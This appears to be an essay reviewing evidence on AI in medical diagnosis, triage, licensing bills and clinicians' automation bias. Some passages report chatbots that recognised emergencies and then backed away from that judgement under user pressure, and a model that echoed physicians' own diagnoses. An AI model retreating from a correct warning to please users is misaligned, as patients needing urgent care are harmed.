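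*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the physician or system being tested asks for it. If they order a test that the original article never mentioned, the model invents a plausible result, so that a missing answer doesn't give away which tests matter. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one, and the exercise adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

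MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In the 2025 version, the panel helped most with cost. OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy at $7,850 a case, while the panel reached 79.9% at $2,397.

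*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, in the published study, the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The second comparison is more useful for this debate because few patients have a disease unusual enough for a journal article.

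The gap is large, but the physicians worked under conditions that most would try to avoid in practice. They were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. Access to references alone raised their score by 14 percentage points, which suggests how much working conditions matter. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had already cautioned against treating the preprint's results as proof that AI can stand in for missing clinicians.

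A specialist team might close much of the gap. But some patients can see only a busy generalist, and for them the lone generalist is the relevant comparison, which gives the argument from scarcity some force. A more serious problem is that the study stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't show that anyone got better treatment. Published puzzles also can't test whether a system would correctly order no tests for a tired patient who needs none. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

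### A licence for AI

The Cicero Institute wants states to license such systems as a new kind of healthcare provider. It published its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) in January and a renamed second version in August. The company that runs the service would hold the licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the system does and how dangerous the patient's condition is.

| What the system does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical conditions | Critical or urgent conditions |
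|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Advises | No licence | No licence | Licence if the advice replaces a clinician's judgement |
| Acts while a clinician can intervene | Licence if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence | Licence |
| Acts alone | Licence | Licence | Licence |

A new licence would normally be provisional for at least two years. During that time the state could limit where the system is used, how many patients it serves and which conditions it covers, and could require physicians to review a set number of cases before it works alone. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that the system "meets or exceeds human benchmarks" for its services. Patients would have to acknowledge that they are dealing with an autonomous AI without routine human oversight. The bill would also ban advertising during a consultation.

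This is close to what a careful supporter of autonomy would ask for, although much depends on which humans set the benchmark. Other parts of the bill are less careful. If the state takes too long to decide on an application, usually more than 90 days, the company gets a temporary provisional licence once it swears that it has met the minimum requirements. A new rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do needs the support of two-thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. The AMA wants developers to prove that a system is safe, but the bill largely requires the regulator to prove that a restriction is necessary.

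The bill also lets some patients use a system despite limits on where it can be used or by how many people, if a physician refers them or attests to their need. These patients include people who can't see a suitable clinician in time, which follows from the argument about scarcity. But they also include people with several chronic diseases, and trials are least likely to have covered their combinations of illness and medicines.

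Iowa legislators have considered a similar licence in *House Study Bill 766* (2026). Opposition came quickly. Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), the March resolution to the AMA against licensing AI, cites the Cicero bill. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports fears that the Cicero bill would weaken protections for patients.

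### From one task to general practice

A system's accuracy at reading retinas doesn't show that it can assess chest pain, and success on written cases may not carry over to a clinic. M3 Global Research, a market-research company, describes a 2026 study in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. The researchers judged that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously.

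For those who favour autonomy only for defined tasks, retinal screening is a good candidate because the input is a photograph, the software has two possible results, poor images go back to staff, and the trial took place in the kind of clinic that would use it. These reasons don't depend on the software being good at medicine in general. Requiring software to match a physician at everything before it can work alone would also rule out laboratory machines that count blood cells.

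The objection is harder to answer when it concerns which patients the system should assess, because somebody has to decide that first. A man with diabetes who suddenly loses vision in one eye needs urgent care, not a yearly screening, and a negative result for retinopathy doesn't exclude glaucoma. For eye screening, a nurse with a short checklist can make most of these decisions. For a patient who says only that she feels unwell, working out which task applies is most of the diagnosis. A trial of a general system therefore has to include people it isn't competent to assess, and count how often it refers them to a clinician.

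Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license broader AI systems much as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, including arrangements for supervised and collaborative practice. They note that the FDA's device review works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer.

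The analogy with new doctors is more useful for supervision than for examinations. A medical board can test a doctor on a sample of medicine because people who can do the sampled tasks can usually do similar ones, or know when to ask for help. Nobody can yet infer this as safely about software, which may solve a rare case and then miss something a student would notice. The case for autonomy is therefore stronger when systems are given it one task at a time. Automated insulin delivery already adjusts doses without a clinician deciding each one, and Utah is trying AI for prescription renewals. Success with either would be a reason to test another task, but that task would still need its own comparison with usual care.

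## The case for giving decision support directly to patients

Under a strict assistive rule, only clinicians use decision support, so patients benefit from it only through a clinician. This leaves out people who can't reach one because it is Saturday night, the nearest practice has no appointments for three weeks, or they can't pay. It also leaves out people who disagree with a clinician's advice, since all they can do is find another clinician.

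If a patient's warfarin is missing from her record, her physician gets no warning when prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which interacts with it. But she knows what she takes, and if she could enter both drugs herself, a simple interaction rule would catch the mistake.

Many patients already consult software on their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbots advise patients on the urgency of their symptoms, cites a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF. In that poll, 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. American law generally treats decision support made for patients as a medical device, but general-purpose chatbots reach the public without device review.

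### Three things called empowerment

Supporters of direct access often say that it empowers patients. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues use the word to mean helping patients understand health information, manage their own conditions and share in decisions. Empowerment can mean at least three things, and an assistive rule affects each differently.

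| Kind of empowerment | What the woman on warfarin could do | What a strict assistive rule leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding her condition | Learn that this antibiotic makes her warfarin stronger | General reference works, and whatever her clinician explains |
| Choosing among options | Learn that another antibiotic would suit her, and ask for it | A choice among the options her clinician mentions |
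| Acting without permission | Get a blood test or the other antibiotic herself | Nothing |

A good clinician can explain a great deal, so in principle patients can still understand their care under the rule, but in practice clinicians are short of time. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put a routine primary care visit at 15 to 20 minutes in the United States and often ten minutes or less in Britain and Japan, in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. The rule limits patients' choice more than their understanding, because a patient can't ask for an option she has never heard of.

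Even without the assistive rule, however, prescription laws would still stop a patient from acting without permission. A chatbot can correctly recommend nitrofurantoin at midnight, but she still needs a prescription to get it. Evidence that chatbots help patients understand their illnesses therefore doesn't show that patients can do more about them. That would also require changes to the rules on tests and drugs, such as those Utah has begun to make for prescription renewals.

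### Whose decision it is

The argument from self-determination starts from the patient's right to refuse treatment, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes. If the decision is hers, she seems entitled to whatever would help her make it well, and anyone who wants to reserve decision support for clinicians has to explain why she shouldn't have it.

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, took this further in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), arguing that the reasons for informed consent also support a right to buy medicines without a prescription. She finds it odd that a patient may refuse a drug that would save her life but may not take one her doctor thinks unwise. A common reply is that refusing treatment only requires others to leave the patient alone, while getting a drug requires somebody to supply it. Flanigan can answer that if a pharmacist is willing to sell,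 the patient is only asking the state not to interfere. Antibiotics are a harder case for her, because needless courses help resistant bacteria spread to other people.

These objections barely apply to advice. A patient who reads that two drugs interact puts nobody else at risk, so self-determination supports access to advice much more strongly than access to drugs. The argument assumes that the advice helps her decide according to her own values, which it won't do if it is wrong or skewed toward someone else's priorities.

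Limited access to clinicians is a reason to give patients decision support directly, whether or not they have a right to it. Most people see a clinician for a few hours a year at most and look after themselves the rest of the time. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, call access to clinical expertise "both episodic and globally scarce", and they expect software that reasons well about symptoms to make care cheaper and more consistent. The argument is weaker where people without a doctor also lack other resources, as they often do. Dullabh and colleagues warn that patients who are unused to technology, or to finding health information online, may struggle with these tools and end up feeling less in control than before.

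### Patients who set their own warfarin dose

Patients have adjusted their own warfarin doses for decades. The drug's effect varies with diet, illness and other medicines, so people who take it need regular blood tests. The test gives the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly the blood clots. Most patients aim for a value between 2 and 3. Below that range they risk a clot, and above it they risk bleeding.

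Portable meters let patients measure their INR at home from a drop of blood. *Self-monitoring and self-management of oral anticoagulation* (2010) describes two ways to use the reading. In self-testing, the patient calls a clinic, which tells her what dose to take. In self-management, she looks up the dose in a schedule that she and her clinic agreed beforehand. For a reading of 3.6, for example, the schedule might list a cut of a tenth in her weekly dose and another test in a week. The schedule may be a printed table, but like software it turns her data into a dose without a clinician making the decision that day.

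The systematic review *Is self-monitoring an effective option for people receiving long-term vitamin K antagonist therapy?* pooled 21 trials with 8,394 participants taking warfarin or similar drugs. Patients who monitored themselves had 42% fewer clots than patients under standard care. All of that reduction came from the self-management trials, in which patients tested at home and set their own dose. Their risk of a clot fell by about half (a risk ratio of 0.51). When patients tested at home but a clinic set the dose, the risk hardly changed (0.99).

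Patients could achieve this simply by taking more warfarin, but that would also cause more bleeding. A 2016 Cochrane review by Carl Heneghan and colleagues, however, found no increase in major bleeding among patients who monitored or managed their own treatment.

This result counts against the view that a clinician should decide each dose. It doesn't prove that patients choose better doses than clinics, because the self-testing and self-management trials recruited different people. Patients who manage themselves may also test more often, correct the dose the same day, and think harder about their tablets. But those are advantages of letting patients decide, and a clinic would find them hard to copy.

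The results also come from willing patients with training. *Oral anticoagulation with vitamin K inhibitors and determinants of successful self-management* describes a programme in the Basque Country that taught patients about their condition, the meter and dose adjustment. Only 26% of those invited agreed to take part. *Patient Self-Management of Oral Anticoagulation with Vitamin K Antagonists in Everyday Practice* followed 1,140 trained patients in Switzerland for a median of 4.3 years and found 0.4 clots and 1.1 major bleeds per 100 patients per year. These rates are low, but half the patients were under about 54 when they trained, which is young for people on anticoagulants. *Long-term effectiveness and safety of self-management of oral anticoagulants* (Menéndez-Jándula, García-Erce and colleagues, 2019) studied a Spanish programme in which patients still saw a physician every six months.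 The evidence is good enough to offer self-management to anyone who wants it and can learn it, but it does not justify closing the clinics.

### Software that sets insulin doses

In automated insulin delivery, software decides when to adjust a patient's insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, the software predicts where the level is heading, and a pump gives more insulin, less, or none. Most systems are hybrids, in which the patient still has to enter meals. A clinician prescribes the equipment, helps choose the settings and reviews the records later, but does not make the daily adjustments. The software therefore acts autonomously and patients use it directly, so a rule requiring clinicians to make every decision would forbid it.

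*Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary insulin pump, hybrid systems increased the share of the day patients spent in the target glucose range by about 20 percentage points, and advanced hybrids by about 24. That is four and a half to six more hours a day. For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a similar gain of 22 points.

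Most of the type 1 trials were small and had some industry support. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and they were very uncertain about the effect on low glucose, which matters most for safety because too much insulin can kill within hours. One six-month trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, was reassuring. Among participants whose diabetes was already fairly well controlled, the share of time spent with low glucose was 4.8 percentage points lower with the automated system than with injections.

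Some patients built such a system themselves before the first commercial hybrid reached the market. They wrote software that connected their own sensors and pumps, and shared it online without anyone's permission. In 2022 Mercedes Burnside and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a randomised trial of an open-source system in 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes. Those who used the system spent 14 percentage points more of their time with their glucose in the target range than those whose pumps did not adjust themselves.

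Warfarin schedules and insulin pumps adjust one drug to keep one number within a range. Patients can measure that number, so a bad dose shows up within minutes or hours for insulin and within days for warfarin, often in time to correct it. They also get training, including on what to do about a dangerous reading. A man who asks a chatbot whether his headache needs an ambulance has none of these protections. The headache could have dozens of causes, he has no meter to check the answer against, and nobody has taught him how to describe it.

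### What people get from a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well the public copes with such questions in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote ten short medical scenarios. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being in these situations, say what might be wrong, and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

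When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in about 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a relevant condition.

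Part of the trouble was that many people left out important details, and the models often answered without asking for them. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

More went wrong after the model answered. The model suggested a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but about half of these correct suggestions were left out of the participant's final answer. They usually appeared alongside wrong ones, and participants had no good way to tell which were right.

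The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill, and somebody in pain may describe it better or worse. Its models also date from 2024. A newer model might name the condition in 99% of cases, but that improvement alone would do little for a user who doesn't mention the stiff neck.

### Letting the software ask the questions

Breda and colleagues at Google tested a way to get missing details from people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini model. In one version the user steered the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew more information from the user, mostly by interviewing them before offering a diagnosis. The researchers then compared the chatbot's list of five possible conditions with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them.

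The four versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Whether the questions followed the standard medical history or were chosen by the model made no clear difference. For 517 participants, the researchers also asked clinicians to diagnose from the same conversations. The software's lists were more likely than the clinicians' diagnoses to include the right one (odds ratio 2.56).

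The clinicians were at a disadvantage, since they couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. Participants may also have misreported their diagnoses. Still, this is good evidence that software can get ordinary people to provide much of the missing information. It is weaker evidence on the other problem that Bean and colleagues found, because the Google study scored the list on the screen and not what the participant concluded from it. Someone whose correct diagnosis is third on a list of five may still worry about the first and do nothing about the third.

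### Recognising an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its advice on how urgently a person needs care. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in 52% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the physicians judged necessary. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), it did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it listed early signs of respiratory failure and still advised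 waiting.

The 52% figure has not held up well. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, so the four produced 64 answers. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

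Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 cases to six other models and changed the format. The results for the four emergencies varied a good deal:

| How the model received the case and answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as a miss advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or sooner. For the diabetic patient who described only symptoms, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Many doctors would give the same advice over the telephone, but it counted as a miss.

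This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it, and all six models struggled with the asthma case that gave only symptoms. Their criticism also doesn't address what may be the most worrying result from Mount Sinai. The chatbot was supposed to show a crisis line to people at risk of suicide, but it did so more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves. The Mount Sinai team advises people with chest pain, shortness of breath or similar symptoms to seek care directly, but doesn't tell them to give up health chatbots.

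A single answer is a poor test of triage. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a vague symptom that needs an ambulance if it comes with weakness on one side of the body, but very little if the user skipped a meal and recovered quickly, so the chatbot has to ask for more detail. Longer conversations bring a different risk. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, in which software simulated users with the languages and constraints of real ones. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but then backed away from that judgement. User satisfaction ratings would have rewarded this failure, because people like to hear that they needn't go to hospital. The developers corrected the fault before releasing the revised safety layer or expanding the services. However, Bean and colleagues found that simulated users don't reveal all the mistakes that real ones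 make.

Few trials have tested triage tools on real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies. All four were done in rich countries and tested tools that followed fixed rules rather than language models.

### Errors that patients cannot see

The main objection to direct access is that patients can't tell good advice from bad. A clinician who reads "nitrofurantoin" beside a result showing kidney failure might notice the problem, but most patients don't know that kidney function matters for this drug. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. The lay sample was small, with an average age of about 25,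 but Dullabh and colleagues also cite emerging evidence that patients mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led review of 888 answers from four chatbots. Between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were unsafe. The companies have since released better models, so these percentages are probably out of date. But even a much lower rate would mean many unsafe answers when hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots medical questions.

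Supporters of direct access reply that few of these patients have a doctor at hand, so the fair comparison is with a web search or no advice at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes web search results as fragmented and inconsistent, and notes that they can put rare and frightening diseases at the top. Older online symptom checkers were accurate only 20% to 40% of the time, according to the research that Breda and colleagues review.

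Chatbots should be compared with what people normally use, but when Bean and colleagues did this, the chatbots did no better. Supporters therefore need a trial in which newer models, preferably ones that interview the user, lead people to better decisions than a search engine does.

They also need to know what people would have done without the advice. Imagine 1,000 people who each need to see a doctor today. A chatbot tells 800 of them to go and the rest to stay at home, and they all obey. If 600 would have gone without the advice, the chatbot sends 200 more people to a doctor. If 900 would have gone, 100 fewer people see one. So the same chatbot can help people who tend to put off seeing a doctor and harm people who would have gone promptly, and an average over both groups would hide this.

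### Reading the output together

Some ethicists would rather have the patient and the clinician interpret the output together. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting what a system produces, an idea it takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant. It objects that most writers on decision support bring patients in only to state their values. Patients also know things that bear on whether the output is correct. If a system recommends a higher warfarin dose because the last INR was low, a patient who halves her tablets to save money can explain the low reading, which removes the reason for the higher dose.

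Using decision support together with a clinician helps the patient understand the choice and take a real part in it, and the clinician can notice errors she can't see. It doesn't help people who can't get an appointment. It also takes time, although patients can do some of the work beforehand.

Tan and colleagues, also at Google, tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a visit. It asks about the problem, explains what is likely to happen and draws up questions for the clinician. The control group used the same language model with minimal instructions. Of the people who used the structured version, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of the controls, and 81% felt confident they knew what to ask, compared with 67%. But the surveys covered only 460 conversations, although 5,960 people had enrolled, and nobody measured whether the visits went better. The patients' ratings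 also did not correlate significantly with those of clinicians who reviewed the conversations, which fits the worry that patients can't judge the quality of the advice.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, and users were more often young, male and employed, so the benefits of access may go mainly to people who already do fairly well.

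The offer alone reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Few patients used the chatbot, so the estimated effect on those who did was much larger, a 27-point fall in prescriptions. Total spending didn't change, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term. They couldn't tell whether patients were better off, because some who went without a prescription may have needed one, and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

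The chatbot's advice had pointed in the same direction. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug it recommended than over an unnecessary scan. If they are right, patients who thought they were forming their own view were partly adopting the company's. McDougall's worry about hidden values therefore applies here too, although there is no physician to hold responsible. A developer could reduce the problem by having the chatbot explain the risks of tests as carefully as those of drugs.

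The experiment also shows how joint interpretation can go wrong. Physicians found patients with chatbot access easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but less willing to follow advice. The patients were less satisfied with the visit and thought communication had gone less smoothly. The changes in prescribing and testing came mostly from physicians who described themselves as open to patients' views, and were largely absent among those who insisted on their authority. A patient who brings a chatbot's answer to a physician who insists on authority may get the same prescription they would have received without it, but have less confidence in that prescription.

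## Do clinicians follow wrong advice?

The case for clinician control depends on the assumption that clinicians will catch errors in a system's advice when they review it. Researchers test this by giving clinicians advice known to be wrong and seeing whether they follow it.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose physicians get 60% of a set of cases right on their own, 80% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Overreliance lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But in an experiment that compares only correct advice with wrong advice, the gap is 30 points, and 20 of those come from the benefit of correct advice. Some of the best-known experiments make only this comparison.

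### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

When a system recommends nitrofurantoin for a patient with failing kidneys, a physician who sees the recommendation before thinking about the case tends to start from it. People who start from a suggestion usually don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. A physician who started from the kidney results might never consider the drug.

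Accepting the advice also takes only one click, while checking it means opening the laboratory results. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, describes this difference in effort as a main reason clinicians overlook errors. According to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when advice is harder to check.

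Time pressure makes advice harder to check. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found that people over-relied on AI more when they had to decide quickly. A trial registration on MedPath, a database of clinical trials, also lists tiredness during long shifts and financial incentives that reward speed as factors, but the trial didn't test either.

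A record of correct advice also makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, though relying on such a record can be reasonable. If a system errs once in 200 cases and each check takes two minutes, a clinician spends almost seven hours checking for each error she could find. That time is well spent if the error might kill someone, but few people can stay alert through a month of checks that find nothing.

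Language models may add to the problem because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The review also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Much of overreliance may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would remain if a colleague replaced the software.

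### Radiologists and mammograms

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating each time. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

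| Radiologists' experience | With correct suggestions | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, presumably because they had firmer views of their own to weigh against the suggestion. But even the very experienced ones got most of these mammograms wrong.

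The experiment is good evidence that radiologists of any experience can be misled, but its figures are a poor guide to how often this happens. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new product, but no AI was involved. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions, so the differences it shows overstate the harm from overreliance.

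Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when they had the AI. The result resembles the case of the missing warfarin record. The study did compare the readers with their own unaided work, but it was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

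### Errors in written cases

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether physicians who know about language models are harder to mislead. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to critically evaluate a model's output, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

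Physicians given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians given the altered recommendations, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These physicians were free to ignore the advice, so the trial is closer to ordinary practice than one in which participants must respond to every suggestion. But a physician who spotted all three errors and ignored the recommendations would still have had less help than one in the control group, so some of the 14 points reflect the loss of good advice. The trial can't show how many, because it had no group without advice.

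In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel 21 short fictional cases each, 11 of which came with a wrong recommendation. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones.

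The lower average trust could come mostly from participants who rejected the advice, so it doesn't show that people knowingly accepted advice they doubted. It is safer to conclude that a hospital can't assume its staff will reject bad advice just because they report trusting it less.

The participants also learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost points accordingly. By the end they had seen the system be wrong more often than right, yet their trust had fallen by only about half a point. The study has obvious weaknesses, since most participants were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses, and the researchers didn't verify anyone's credentials.

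Inexperienced clinicians may be especially easy to mislead. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines behaviour relevant to autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four children, two with the software's help. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. The clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

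The zero is weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that trainees faced wrong advice in only about four decisions and trained clinicians in about six. The trained clinicians did better with wrong advice than with correct advice (67% against 56%), probably by chance. The mammography experiment is firmer evidence that experience protects clinicians from following wrong advice.

### Withholding doubtful advice

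A system could avoid misleading clinicians by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. Each condition has its own treatment, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for every patient.

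All the clinicians first treated three patients without help. The researchers then randomly gave 125 of them a system that showed all its predictions, and 134 a version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". For the conditions that the system got wrong, the results were:

| | No system | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
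| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is one of the better estimates of the harm from overreliance, because it compares wrong advice with no advice. Withholding the advice reversed part of the fall. It brought unnecessary treatment (errors of commission) back to about its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat conditions (errors of omission) as often as they did when shown the wrong advice.

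When the system didn't mention a condition, the clinicians may have concluded that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the omission didn't rule it out. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the system did mention came to mind more easily. The remaining errors matter because leaving one of these patients untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

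The experiment also tested the remedy under favourable conditions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it would still show wrong predictions when that estimate was low. However, when the system withheld its errors, clinicians who had used decision support before regained all their lost accuracy, while newcomers regained only about a quarter. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so something other than practice may explain the difference.

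### Other remedies

If anchoring is the problem, clinicians could form their own view before they see the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American physicians, who saw a customised GPT-4's assessment either before or after making their own. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's assessment first did significantly better, by about nine points.

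This is weak evidence against deciding first, because the researchers did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. The AI alone scored almost 90%, so a physician who anchored on its answer usually benefited. A fair test would measure what happens when the AI is wrong.

The trial did reveal a different problem with having physicians decide first. They gave the AI their own answers along with the case, and it tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers didn't fully prevent this. If the AI only repeats a physician's diagnoses, it can't help her catch her errors. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing her the result only after she has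 given that answer.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent findings that explanations don't consistently reduce clinicians' overreliance on software and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and may not match how the software reached it. An explanation is more useful if it gives the clinician something to check. Anyone who had seen the laboratory results could spot the error with nitrofurantoin if the explanation were "suitable because kidney function is normal". "Recommended first-line treatment" would make the advice sound better without helping them find the error.

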